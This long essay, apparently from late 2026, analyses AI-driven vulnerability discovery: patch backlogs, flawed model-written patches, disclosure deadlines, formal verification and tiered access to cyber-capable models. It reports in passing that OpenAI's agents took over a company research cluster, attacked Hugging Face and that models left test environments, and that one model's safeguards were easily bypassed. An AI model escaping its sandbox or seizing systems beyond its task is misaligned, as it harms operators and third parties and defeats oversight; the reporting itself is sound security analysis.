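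When Anthropic said that patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. The average probably covers only finished patches, which would leave out the slowest cases.

The 5,087 flaws reported by November were in 680 projects, an average of seven or eight each. Many projects could probably handle that number over several months if they received no other reports. But the flaws are unlikely to be spread evenly, and Anthropic is one of many organisations sending reports.

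Companies that fix their own code have done much better. They can tell paid staff to drop other work and make repairs, whereas most open-source fixes have to wait for a volunteer to find time. Cyber Daily (2026) reports that Mozilla released 61 security fixes for Firefox in February, 76 in March and 423 in April. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable to the 629 open-source patches, because an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a widely used library.

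### Can models write the fixes?

If models could also write reliable patches, the shortage of people would matter much less. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this for 1Password, which makes a password manager, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including one each in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Each flaw became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fix in training. The real fixes were complicated and involved changes in several places.

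The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches under three arrangements. The model had a single try in the first, could revise its patch after an automatic check in the second, and worked without a set procedure in the third. The researchers also varied the instructions, some of which were incomplete or wrong, as a hurried developer's might be. Both models then graded every patch, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. The researchers excluded attempts in which a model had tried to look up the official fix.

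A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and caused no unwanted change in the program's behavior. The researchers had expected the models to fail or create new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time. The results were worse, and both models had low success rates.

The failures took several forms, which the photo library can illustrate. Suppose the library copies captions both when it opens a photo and when a user edits the caption. A model might add the missing check to the first copy and overlook the second. It might reject only the oversized photo in the bug report and leave the underlying mistake in the code, so a slightly different photo still causes the crash. Or it might stop the overflow by cutting every caption to 100 characters, which is safe but damages users' photos. Rejecting only the reported photo is especially dangerous, because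 the patch passes its tests and the maintainer marks the flaw as fixed.

The best contrary evidence comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA reported that the competing systems patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, and produced patches for 11 of the 18 real ones. They did this in 2025, with weaker models. However, the competition scored patches mainly with automated tests, which a fragile patch can pass. The 2,100 fixes by Claude Security's customers show that companies find the model's patches good enough to use, but they don't show how many would meet 1Password's standard.

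These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Many flaws, like the missing caption check, can be fixed with a line or two of code, which a model can often write correctly. 1Password deliberately chose flaws that needed more than that. Its study is good evidence that nobody should let a model patch a complicated flaw unsupervised. The researchers also conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix known flaws, but six difficult cases can't establish that for software in general.

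Models can therefore save maintainers much of the work of writing patches but little of the work of checking them. A skilled person who knows the program still has to decide whether a patch fixes the cause of the vulnerability, and people who can do that were already scarce.

### Help for maintainers

Anthropic now includes a proposed patch with its reports when it has one, labeled so that maintainers know where it came from. This reduces the work of fixing each flaw. Anthropic's policy is also to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. Pacing keeps volunteer maintainers from being overwhelmed, but it also means that Anthropic knows about some flaws for longer before the maintainers do.

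By contrast, OSS Scanner, the scanning service Anthropic launched in October, sends results to maintainers immediately, without human review. Important open-source projects can sign up for free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. This avoids the two-year queue, but maintainers have to weed out the false alarms themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This restriction is sensible, but it means the service offers least to the projects that are furthest behind.

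Anthropic has also provided funding. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* lists $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use credits to search code, draft patches and sort reports, but not to pay their rent. Since what's lacking is mostly skilled people's time, a dollar in cash would probably help an overloaded project more than a dollar in credits, though credits presumably cost Anthropic less.

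### Shorter deadlines for the same people

Anthropic is cutting its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30, and will bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply from the maintainer, down from 30. Anthropic argues that the old deadlines assumed that people fix flaws at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw soon, and that neither assumption still holds.

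The second part of this argument is much stronger than the first. Several developers now have models that can find the same flaws, as the server firmware case showed. But 1Password's results suggest that models have not yet made difficult repairs quick. A maintainer who accepts a bad patch to meet a deadline may also be worse off than one who takes longer.

The policy allows exceptions to its deadlines. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is slow to update, such as critical infrastructure systems, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The deadlines don't apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner.

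Anthropic had trouble keeping even to the old 90-day limit. In November it said that it had not published some serious flaws within 90 days of reporting them, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Such flexibility is reasonable when maintainers are overloaded, but a deadline motivates people only if they expect it to be enforced.

Deadlines also affect companies and volunteers differently. A company facing publication of a flaw can assign more engineers to fix it, but a volunteer with a full-time job has nobody to assign, so a shorter deadline may mean that more flaws become public without a fix. Users would at least learn of the danger and could stop using the affected feature, but attackers would learn of it too. Shorter deadlines are therefore easier to defend for commercial software than for small volunteer projects, unless the help reaches those projects first.

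### From a finished fix to a protected machine

Maintainers have released the 629 patches in Anthropic's count, but nobody knows how many affected machines have them. A phone app may be updated within days, but other software takes much longer.

The 18-year-old firmware flaw that Google's and Anthropic's models both found shows how long a fix can take to reach servers. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), which draws on The Hacker News, the fix entered the EDK II source code on October 15, but each manufacturer still had to release its own update for each server model before those servers could be protected. The manufacturer HPE lists corrected versions dated November 11 to 13, about six months after Google found the flaw. Other updates were still arriving, one server model at a time, at the start of December.

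Server owners then have to install the firmware updates. This normally means restarting the machine, and a failed update can leave it unable to start, so careful organisations test the update on a few machines first and wait for a planned maintenance period. Even if a model could write a perfect patch in an hour, these steps would take almost as long as they do now.

In May, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. The advice makes sense when attackers can work quickly, but organisations rely on testing to catch updates that would stop their systems from working.

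An organisation that patches faster therefore accepts a greater risk of breaking its own systems. Anthropic also recommends some older precautions, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping detailed logs. These can make an attack harder to carry out or easier to notice while the owners wait for a patch, though they don't remove the flaw.

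## Does finding flaws first leave defenders better off?

The usual argument for searching is that defenders can find and close the vulnerabilities attackers might exploit before anyone exploits them, as Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* puts it. This argument depends on four premises:

1. Attackers will soon have models about as good as the ones defenders use now.
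2. With those models, attackers would find many of the same flaws.
3. Defenders fix the flaws they find before anyone uses them.
4. A fix hurts attackers more than it helps them.

### How soon will attackers have equal models?

Open-weight models matter most here because anyone can download one and run it privately, so its developer can't ban a criminal who misuses it. The best of them seem to be a few months behind the best closed models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic later tested GLM-5.3 and found that it came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws and that its safeguards were easy to bypass. Mythos Preview had been furthest ahead at writing exploits, so four months is a short lead.

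Open-weight models also find flaws. *Китайская GLM-5.3 против Claude Mythos 5* (Antipov, 2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 107 of which Z.ai counts as critical. *We have Mythos at Home* (Semgrep, 2026) reports that an earlier version, GLM-5.2, beat Claude Opus 4.8 in a test that gave the models only a prompt. Z.ai is advertising its own product and Semgrep sells security tools, so neither source is neutral, but their results agree with Anthropic's finding about a competitor.

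Attackers were already using commercial models. Tessl's *Anthropic details how attackers are weaponising Claude Code* reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. In the most serious case, a state-sponsored group spied on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. It combined Claude Code with freely available security-testing tools so the model could carry out parts of the attack on its own. This is good evidence that models speed up ordinary attacks, but weaker evidence that attackers use them to find zero-days.

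Breach statistics don't settle that question either, because they can't show how many of the exploited flaws a model had found. According to Hive Security (2026), Verizon's 2026 report found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route. Mandiant's figure for 2025 was almost the same.

Defenders with the newest models therefore probably have a head start of several months over criminals. Their lead over governments may be shorter, because governments may have secret models.

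### Would they find the same flaws?

Fixing a flaw protects people only from attackers who would otherwise have found it. If none would have, releasing the fix only alerts them to the flaw. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, raised this objection in 2005 in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* If programs were running out of flaws, people should find fewer as a program ages, but Rescorla found no clear evidence of such a decline. This suggested that programs have so many flaws that two people searching will seldom find the same one, so Rescorla doubted that finding and publishing flaws was worthwhile.

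Researchers later tried to measure directly how often different people find the same flaw. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private collection. They estimated that in a typical year, outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection. The exploits lasted almost seven years on average. Also in 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined over 4,300 flaws, many of them in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

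Both estimates may be right, because they measure different things. RAND studied a private collection, whose owners presumably prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice, and could count a rediscovery only if it became public. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports to software makers, whose most popular products attract many researchers at once.

All of this research was about people. Models could make rediscovery more common, because thousands of users can run the same model on the same code. For example, Google's and Anthropic's models found the same firmware flaw within four months of each other. But models differ in what they find. When the security company Vidoc tried to reproduce Mythos Preview's OpenBSD discovery with two public models, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 failed every time, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos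 crumbles*.

### Echo's comparison of three models

Echo, a company that secures software components, published a more systematic test in November 2026. According to Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects, using the same search software and checks.

The models reported 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that no attacker could reach, which left 121 potential issues. Only one of these was found by all three models, 20 were found by two models, and 100 were found by a single model. The consultancy SRLabs saw a similar pattern when it compared four models on two programs. Its *Beyond Fable* reports that even a much smaller model widened the range of flaws found.

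A defender's work isn't necessarily wasted if an attacker's model finds different flaws, so Echo's result may not support Rescorla, though it seems to. An example with invented numbers shows why.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and an attacker would find 100 of them. A defender searches first and fixes 200, or 20% of the total. If the two search independently, the defender will also have fixed about 20% of the 100 flaws the attacker would find, leaving the attacker with about 80.

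In general, if the defender fixes a share *d* of all flaws and the attacker would independently find *A* of them, the attacker is left with *A* × (1 − *d*). The gain is larger if both tend to notice the same flaws, and smaller if they tend to notice different ones:

| How the two search | Attacker's 100 flaws that the defender fixes | Flaws left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| They tend to notice different flaws | 10 | 90 |
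| Independently | 20 | 80 |
| They tend to notice the same flaws | 60 | 40 |

In the independent case, 180 of the defender's 200 fixes do nothing to stop this attacker, so Rescorla was right that most of the work can be wasted in this sense. But the attacker still loses a fifth of the flaws it would find, and the defender didn't need to know which ones those were.

Removing a fifth of the flaws may prevent less than a fifth of break-ins, because an attacker may need only one flaw. It does more against attacks that chain several flaws together. If an attack needs four particular flaws and each has an 80% chance of surviving the defender's search, the chance that all four survive is only about 41% (0.8⁴). The attacker may be able to replace a flaw that has been fixed, but that takes more work.

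### What Echo's figures imply

Echo's results look much like those of three independent searches. The three models made 143 finds in total, or about 48 each, counting shared issues once for each model that found them. On average, each model found about 16% of the issues that another model found. If the searches were independent, each model would also have found about 16% of all the issues there were to find, which puts the total at roughly 300. Three such searches should produce about 101 issues found by only one model, 19 by two and one by all three. Echo's counts were 100, 20 and one.

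The match is less impressive because the calculation starts from Echo's own totals. It also treats the models as equally good, although Mythos 5.1 found the most flaws. And if some flaws are easier for every model to find, the true total is higher than 300. Still, the calculation shows that the overlap was probably low because each search was far from complete, so a defender who uses only one model leaves most of the flaws for somebody else to find.

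Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, warns that a defender using one model may miss a flaw that an attacker using another is about to exploit. Defenders could use several models to address this. Echo's three searches cost $355 in total and, on the same rough estimate, found about 40% of the issues. Checking the results takes more work. The models rated 45% of the issues as high-severity or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after testing.

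The study can't show that attackers and defenders will usually find different flaws. It covered only three projects. Echo hasn't named them because the maintainers are still dealing with the reports, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Larger budgets would probably increase the overlap, since a model often finds a flaw that it missed on the previous attempt. The overlap could also be different among the most serious flaws, which matter most to attackers. Echo also has an interest in the result, because it sells help with software security and benefits if customers think one model isn't enough.

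### Fixing them in time

Only fixed flaws count towards *d*, and most of the flaws that models have found are still unfixed. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If they patched the same share of the 200 flaws in the example, they would fix 24, or 2.4% of the total, and the attacker would still have about 98 of the original 100.

A head start of about four months is enough for a well-staffed project, which can release a fix within a 90-day deadline and leave users some time to install it. It is too short for software that takes longer to fix. HPE, for example, released corrected server firmware about six months after Google's model found the flaw. An attacker who gets an equally capable model four months later has time to find a flaw in such software before most owners can install a fix. This premise is therefore the weakest of the four at present.

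### Does a patch help attackers more?

In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn recent patches into attacks. In June they reported results for 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the core of Windows. Mythos Preview produced its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. It also produced eight complete attacks on Windows, at about $2,000 each, each giving someone with an ordinary account full control of the machine.

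Before such models, users usually had weeks to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days. Microsoft's automatic update service for businesses, which is faster than most, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Mozilla's fixes were public for a median of 19 days before the corrected version of Firefox came out.

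The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser, and the Windows attacks only work for someone who already has an account on the machine. A criminal would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Anthropic's best public model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, managed two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows attack, even with its safeguards off. That result is less reassuring now than it was in June, because GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, comes close to Mythos Preview.

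In the example, whether a user gains or loses from the patches depends partly on how quickly they update. When the maintainers release their 200 fixes, attackers can learn about all 200 flaws, including the 180 they would have missed, and use them against people who haven't updated. Suppose attackers could otherwise have used their own 20 flaws for *T* days, and a user takes *G* days to update. The user's exposure is 20 × *T* without the fixes and 200 × *G* with them, so the user gains if *T* is more than ten times *G*.

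Someone who updates on day 11 therefore gains if the 20 flaws would otherwise have stayed usable for more than 110 days. That seems likely, since RAND found that zero-day exploits lasted years. The owner of a server updated after six months gains only if the 20 flaws would have stayed usable for more than five years. People who never update don't benefit from the fixes and face 180 extra flaws that attackers know about.

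The calculation ignores differences in severity and assumes that attackers can use every flaw equally well. More overlap would make patches look better. If attackers would have found 60 of the 200 flaws, *T* would need to be only a little over three times *G*. But under any reasonable assumptions, a patch does the most for people who install it quickly and can harm those who can't. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected household devices often can't be patched quickly.

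### Closing off code that nobody needs

Xiao and colleagues think a more lasting solution is to reduce the number of flaws in software, for example by rewriting important components in languages that prevent memory errors. Models can help with this too, and some of the methods work even on flaws nobody has found.

One of these is attack surface reduction, which means limiting how much of a program an attacker can reach. Suppose the photo library can also open an old image format that hardly anyone uses. Switching that format off by default protects most users from every flaw in the code that handles it, including undiscovered ones. Rohlf (2026), in *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, argues that fixing flaws individually doesn't scale well because fixing one reveals nothing about the rest.

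Claude searched 25 open-source projects for unnecessarily exposed code and reported 493 issues (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). Together, the projects had more than five million lines of code and over 17,000 settings. Eleven of them were meant to require a login, but a stranger could reach some code in all 11 without logging in.

Many of the problems came from combinations of settings. *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the software accepted 162 security-related combinations without an error or warning, and 94 of these switched off a protection. In one program, an administrator could require every visitor to present a digital certificate and end up with a server that accepted anyone. That conflict had been there for 21 years. These findings are immediately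 useful because administrators weren't getting protections they had chosen.

The exposed code is a less urgent problem. Anthropic says attackers could not immediately exploit the code it found exposed before login without some other flaw. Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that reducing the attack surface "is the one thing that reliably works", but the benefit here depends on how many undiscovered flaws the exposed code contains, which nobody knows.

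The method also still depends on scarce maintainers, who must handle the 493 issues on top of their other reports. Some of the repairs are difficult. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely, strangers could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature even when an administrator had turned the feature off. The maintainers released a fix, and Claude then found two gaps in it.

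But attack surface reduction reveals less to attackers than patching does. A patch shows them where a flaw was, while closing off a whole feature shows them only that the feature used to be reachable. Attack surface reduction also helps whether or not attackers and defenders notice the same flaws.

### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program can never do certain things. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that the work is well suited to AI because the checker will reject any invalid proof a model produces. Human experts used to need years to verify a program this way, so few projects tried.

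Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which try only a sample of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash or a memory error.

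If a program contained a bug, the proof could not succeed until somebody fixed it. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The finished proofs run to about 180 million lines, which is too long for a person to read, but only the checker needs to read them.

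The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the tests use, so an app that calls other parts gets no protection from the proof. The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V chips and running in a simplified model of Linux, while most phones and servers use other chips. They rule out crashes and memory errors but not most logic errors. When a programmer changes the code, somebody has to repair the proof.

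Bhargavan (2026) argues in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers should state exactly what they have proved and what they have assumed. Otherwise, a user who hears that a library is "verified" could rely on it for something the proof doesn't cover.

Within those limits, a proof can rule out one kind of flaw in one piece of code, including flaws that only the attacker's model would have found, which no amount of searching can do. Extending this to whole systems will take time. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, and recommends other measures for larger programs and for organisations that need results sooner.

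### The next few years and after

In the short run, finding flaws first probably helps people whose software updates itself, such as most users of a modern browser. It helps much less with software whose maintainers are overwhelmed, and it may leave the owners of hospital equipment and old routers worse off until they can update or replace them. Defenders could improve these outcomes without finding more flaws if they spent more of their effort on repairs and on getting updates installed.

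Stopping the search wouldn't protect those owners for long, because attackers with open-weight models can find flaws in the same equipment. The attackers would then have zero-days that nobody was trying to fix. Defenders can reduce the harm by searching first for flaws that attackers are most likely to find and whose fixes will reach users quickly.

The long-run case is stronger because models can check new code before anyone runs it. A flaw that a developer removes before release never needs a public patch, so attackers learn nothing from the repair and users have nothing to install. Attackers also can't search the code first, unless the project develops it in public. Google's Big Sleep already checks some code before release.

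It is harder to say whether defenders can also exhaust the flaws in old code. Rescorla found no sign of this in 2005, but people could then examine only a small part of any large program. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, so curl may have few flaws left. But *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Firefox and Palo Alto Networks had the opposite experience. Firefox is far larger than curl, so small, stable programs may be the first to run out of serious flaws.

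Anthropic expects models to end up helping defenders more than attackers, as fuzzers did. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while a model can also write the exploit. Defenders now have to rely more on preventing flaws and installing fixes quickly, and less on attackers being slow.

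## Should AI developers do this work themselves, or give others the tools?

Defenders gain most from searching for vulnerabilities when they have a better model than attackers do. In 2026, the companies that built the best models had them before anyone else, so they had to choose between searching other people's software themselves and letting others use the models to search it.

### Three arrangements

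Suppose a developer has a new model that could find the missing caption check in the photo library. The developer can run the model itself and report the flaw to the volunteer. It can give access to the model to the volunteer, or to a phone maker whose apps use the library. Or it can release the model to everyone, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

| Arrangement | Who chooses what to search | Who learns of the flaws first | Main weakness |
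|---|---|---|---|
| The developer searches and reports | The developer | The developer | Maintainers get work they may not have asked for |
| The developer lends the model to chosen defenders | Those defenders | Those defenders | Everybody else has to wait |
| The developer releases the model with cyber safeguards | Anyone | Anyone | Safeguards can fail to stop attackers and can block defenders |

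Some products fall in between. Claude Security lets paying customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 and gives them the findings and suggested fixes. Anthropic, quoted in SecurityWeek, says this lets defenders benefit from the model without giving access to the model itself to people who might misuse it. Publishing a model's weights gives up more control than any of the three arrangements, because the developer can no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw access.

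### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7 with 11 other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Partners could search their own code and open-source code.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. The thousand attempts on OpenBSD had cost under $20,000, so $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of that size. Computing costs therefore probably didn't hold the partners back. Anthropic's cash donations were much smaller, at $2.5 million for two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation.

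Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

On October 6, Anthropic made the project part of a larger scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what each level allows.

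| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
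| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. All three tiers include Anthropic's Mythos models and forbid extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks meant to knock a service offline.

Access has widened quickly. In June, Anthropic was still refusing to release models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public because it lacked adequate safeguards against serious misuse, according to CyberScoop. Four months later, independent bug hunters with a passport and a paid subscription could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work. Withholding such models also offered less protection by then, because anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was almost as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

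### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also has levels of access. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI reserved its most capable cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialised work under controlled conditions. OpenAI therefore decides who gets that model, although it wrote in an earlier post about a related scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, that it was not practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". In practice, its approach differs from Anthropic's mainly in how many people it admits at the lower levels.

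In August OpenAI added partnerships with 16 security vendors and separate "Red" and "Blue" programmes, the security trade's names for attacking and defending teams, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says the partners will build the models into products and services that defenders already use. The models could then reach a dentist's office or a small shop that already pays for security software but would never apply for special access.

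According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned in September to offer its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, because it judged that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability.

Google has done a lot of searching for vulnerabilities itself. Its agent Big Sleep reviews Chrome's code, and its Gemini-based system found the server firmware flaw in May. But Google also joined Project Glasswing, which makes sense if different companies' models tend to find different flaws.

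### What a developer can do that others can't

A developer has its model before anyone else does. Many of Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks when the public first heard of it, and Anthropic had it even earlier. Open-weight models seem to be only about four months behind, so a few weeks is a valuable part of the head start.

Developers also find flaws when they test models, because they run some of those tests on real programs as well as practice targets. If a model finds the missing caption check during a test, the developer can either report it or leave users exposed to a danger it knows about. So even a developer that doesn't want to do security work needs people who can check a flaw and write to a maintainer.

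Developers can also afford the computing. Most volunteers could not pay for a $20,000 search, which is a trivial expense for a large AI company. There is also a moral argument that companies should help to reduce a risk they create, rather than leave hospitals and water plants to prepare for it alone. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. The signatories expected such attacks to increase as companies kept building models that could both attack and defend, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

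But wealth and responsibility are reasons for a developer to pay for the work, which it could do by funding maintainers or giving them free access to the model. These reasons don't show that the developer should choose the targets and run the search itself. The arguments from early possession and testing do support the developer doing so, but only until other people get the model.

Owners have the advantage of knowing what their software is supposed to do. Mythos 5 found far more logic errors when researchers told it the rule the code should obey, and an owner can supply that rule. Owners can also search for vulnerabilities at the pace they can fix them.

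An AI developer's own search seems best suited to memory errors in popular open-source code, where a crash proves the flaw is real and the maintainers may not have time to run a model. For logic errors, and for software whose source code is secret, giving the owner access to the model will usually work better.

### Custody of unfixed flaws

A developer that searches widely for vulnerabilities builds up a long list of ways to break into other people's computers. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* warns that the project could inadvertently create a database of vulnerabilities that itself becomes a target. In November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix, and it held tens of thousands of unreviewed candidates.

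One reply is that the flaws exist whether or not Anthropic lists them, and an attacker with a capable model can look for them without stealing anything. Another is that a thief would gain more by stealing the model, which could find many of the same flaws and others. These replies will get stronger as capable models spread. For now, though, a list of confirmed flaws sorted by severity would save a thief months of checking, and any exploits stored with it would save even more time.

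A developer can reduce the danger by reporting flaws sooner, deleting exploits once they are no longer needed, and keeping the remaining data on machines with no outside connection. Anthropic's OSS Scanner already sends its findings to maintainers without waiting for human review, which shortens the time that only Anthropic knows about them.

Lending the model also spreads knowledge of the flaws among the owners of the affected systems, though the developer may still hold some of it. Anthropic normally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, and that data could well describe flaws in the members' own systems. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

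The break-ins during testing are a good reason to doubt developers' security. OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own research clusters, and Anthropic took months to notice one of its incidents. After the damage, OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what its models had done.

A company that runs tests carelessly could still guard a list of flaws well. If it can't, it probably can't guard its models either, and it has those models under all three arrangements. Poor security is therefore a strong reason to demand better protection from every developer, but a weaker reason to object to their searching for flaws.

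### Profiting from the alarm and the cure

Anthropic warns that AI will make attacks easier, and it sells a product that helps prevent them. Anthropic's *Claude Security* advertises the product by citing the more than 500 vulnerabilities that the company's researchers found in open-source software. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, called the restricted launch of Mythos Preview an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to Gizmodo.

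Some people also called the Hugging Face break-in marketing. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of it. Willison replied that, for that to be true, Hugging Face would have to be part of the conspiracy. A similar argument applies to the flaws AI models have found, because Apple, Google and Mozilla have fixed many of them and would have no reason to repair software that wasn't broken.

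This shows that the danger is real, though a real danger can also be good advertising. A patch proves that a flaw existed, but not how soon attackers would have found it or that a worried customer needs this particular product. Claims about timing or need deserve more suspicion, especially when they come with a deadline, as those in the August letter did.

In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios describes them as trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A company in that position benefits if people think its model is both powerful and under control, so outside checks need to cover its safety claims as well as its model's discoveries.

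### Who gets chosen

The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Glasswing's first partners, about 50 in all, were mostly US companies. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to use the model before most of their competitors. Companies without access had to rely on weaker models while hearing that attackers would soon have stronger ones.

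The best defence of this choice is that some partners protect far more people than themselves. When Microsoft fixes Windows or the Linux Foundation helps to fix Linux, every user benefits, including the partners' competitors. This justifies giving early access to the makers of widely used software. The argument is less convincing for a bank, because securing its systems mainly protects its own customers, although banks also search open-source code that others use.

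The October tiers are fairer because anybody can apply for the lowest one. Anthropic's requirements for the higher tiers favour established organisations. A company's own attack-testing team can qualify for Red Team Access by showing, for instance, a recognised security certificate or a paid bug-hunting programme that has run for at least a year, along with evidence of its testers' skill. Small testing firms must show that they have existed for a year and employ at least two certified testers. These requirements are sensible ways to tell professionals from criminals, but a skilled newcomer may not meet them.

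An organisation's nationality can also affect its access. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists, among its grounds for refusal, the risk that somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so American officials can influence who gets the strongest help in testing, say, a European power grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations abroad.

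### Searching without being asked

Anthropic searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities, mostly without being asked. Open-source licences let anyone read the code and run a copy, and looking for flaws in a copy on one's own machine harms nobody. But probing someone else's live server can crash it or expose private data, as happened when models left their test environments.

Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy makes about the same distinction. It covers open-source software in general, but closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to study it.

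Anthropic's promise to pace its reports matters more than getting permission to search for flaws. A volunteer who published a software library for photos as a hobby has no obligation to spend evenings fixing flaws that someone else found, but a private report with a deadline pressures them to do so. Asking first would avoid this. But if the volunteer refuses or doesn't answer, millions of people may be left, without their consent, with a flaw they don't know about. For widely used software, it seems right to search without permission as long as the AI developer helps fix the flaws it finds.

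### Hugging Face's refused requests

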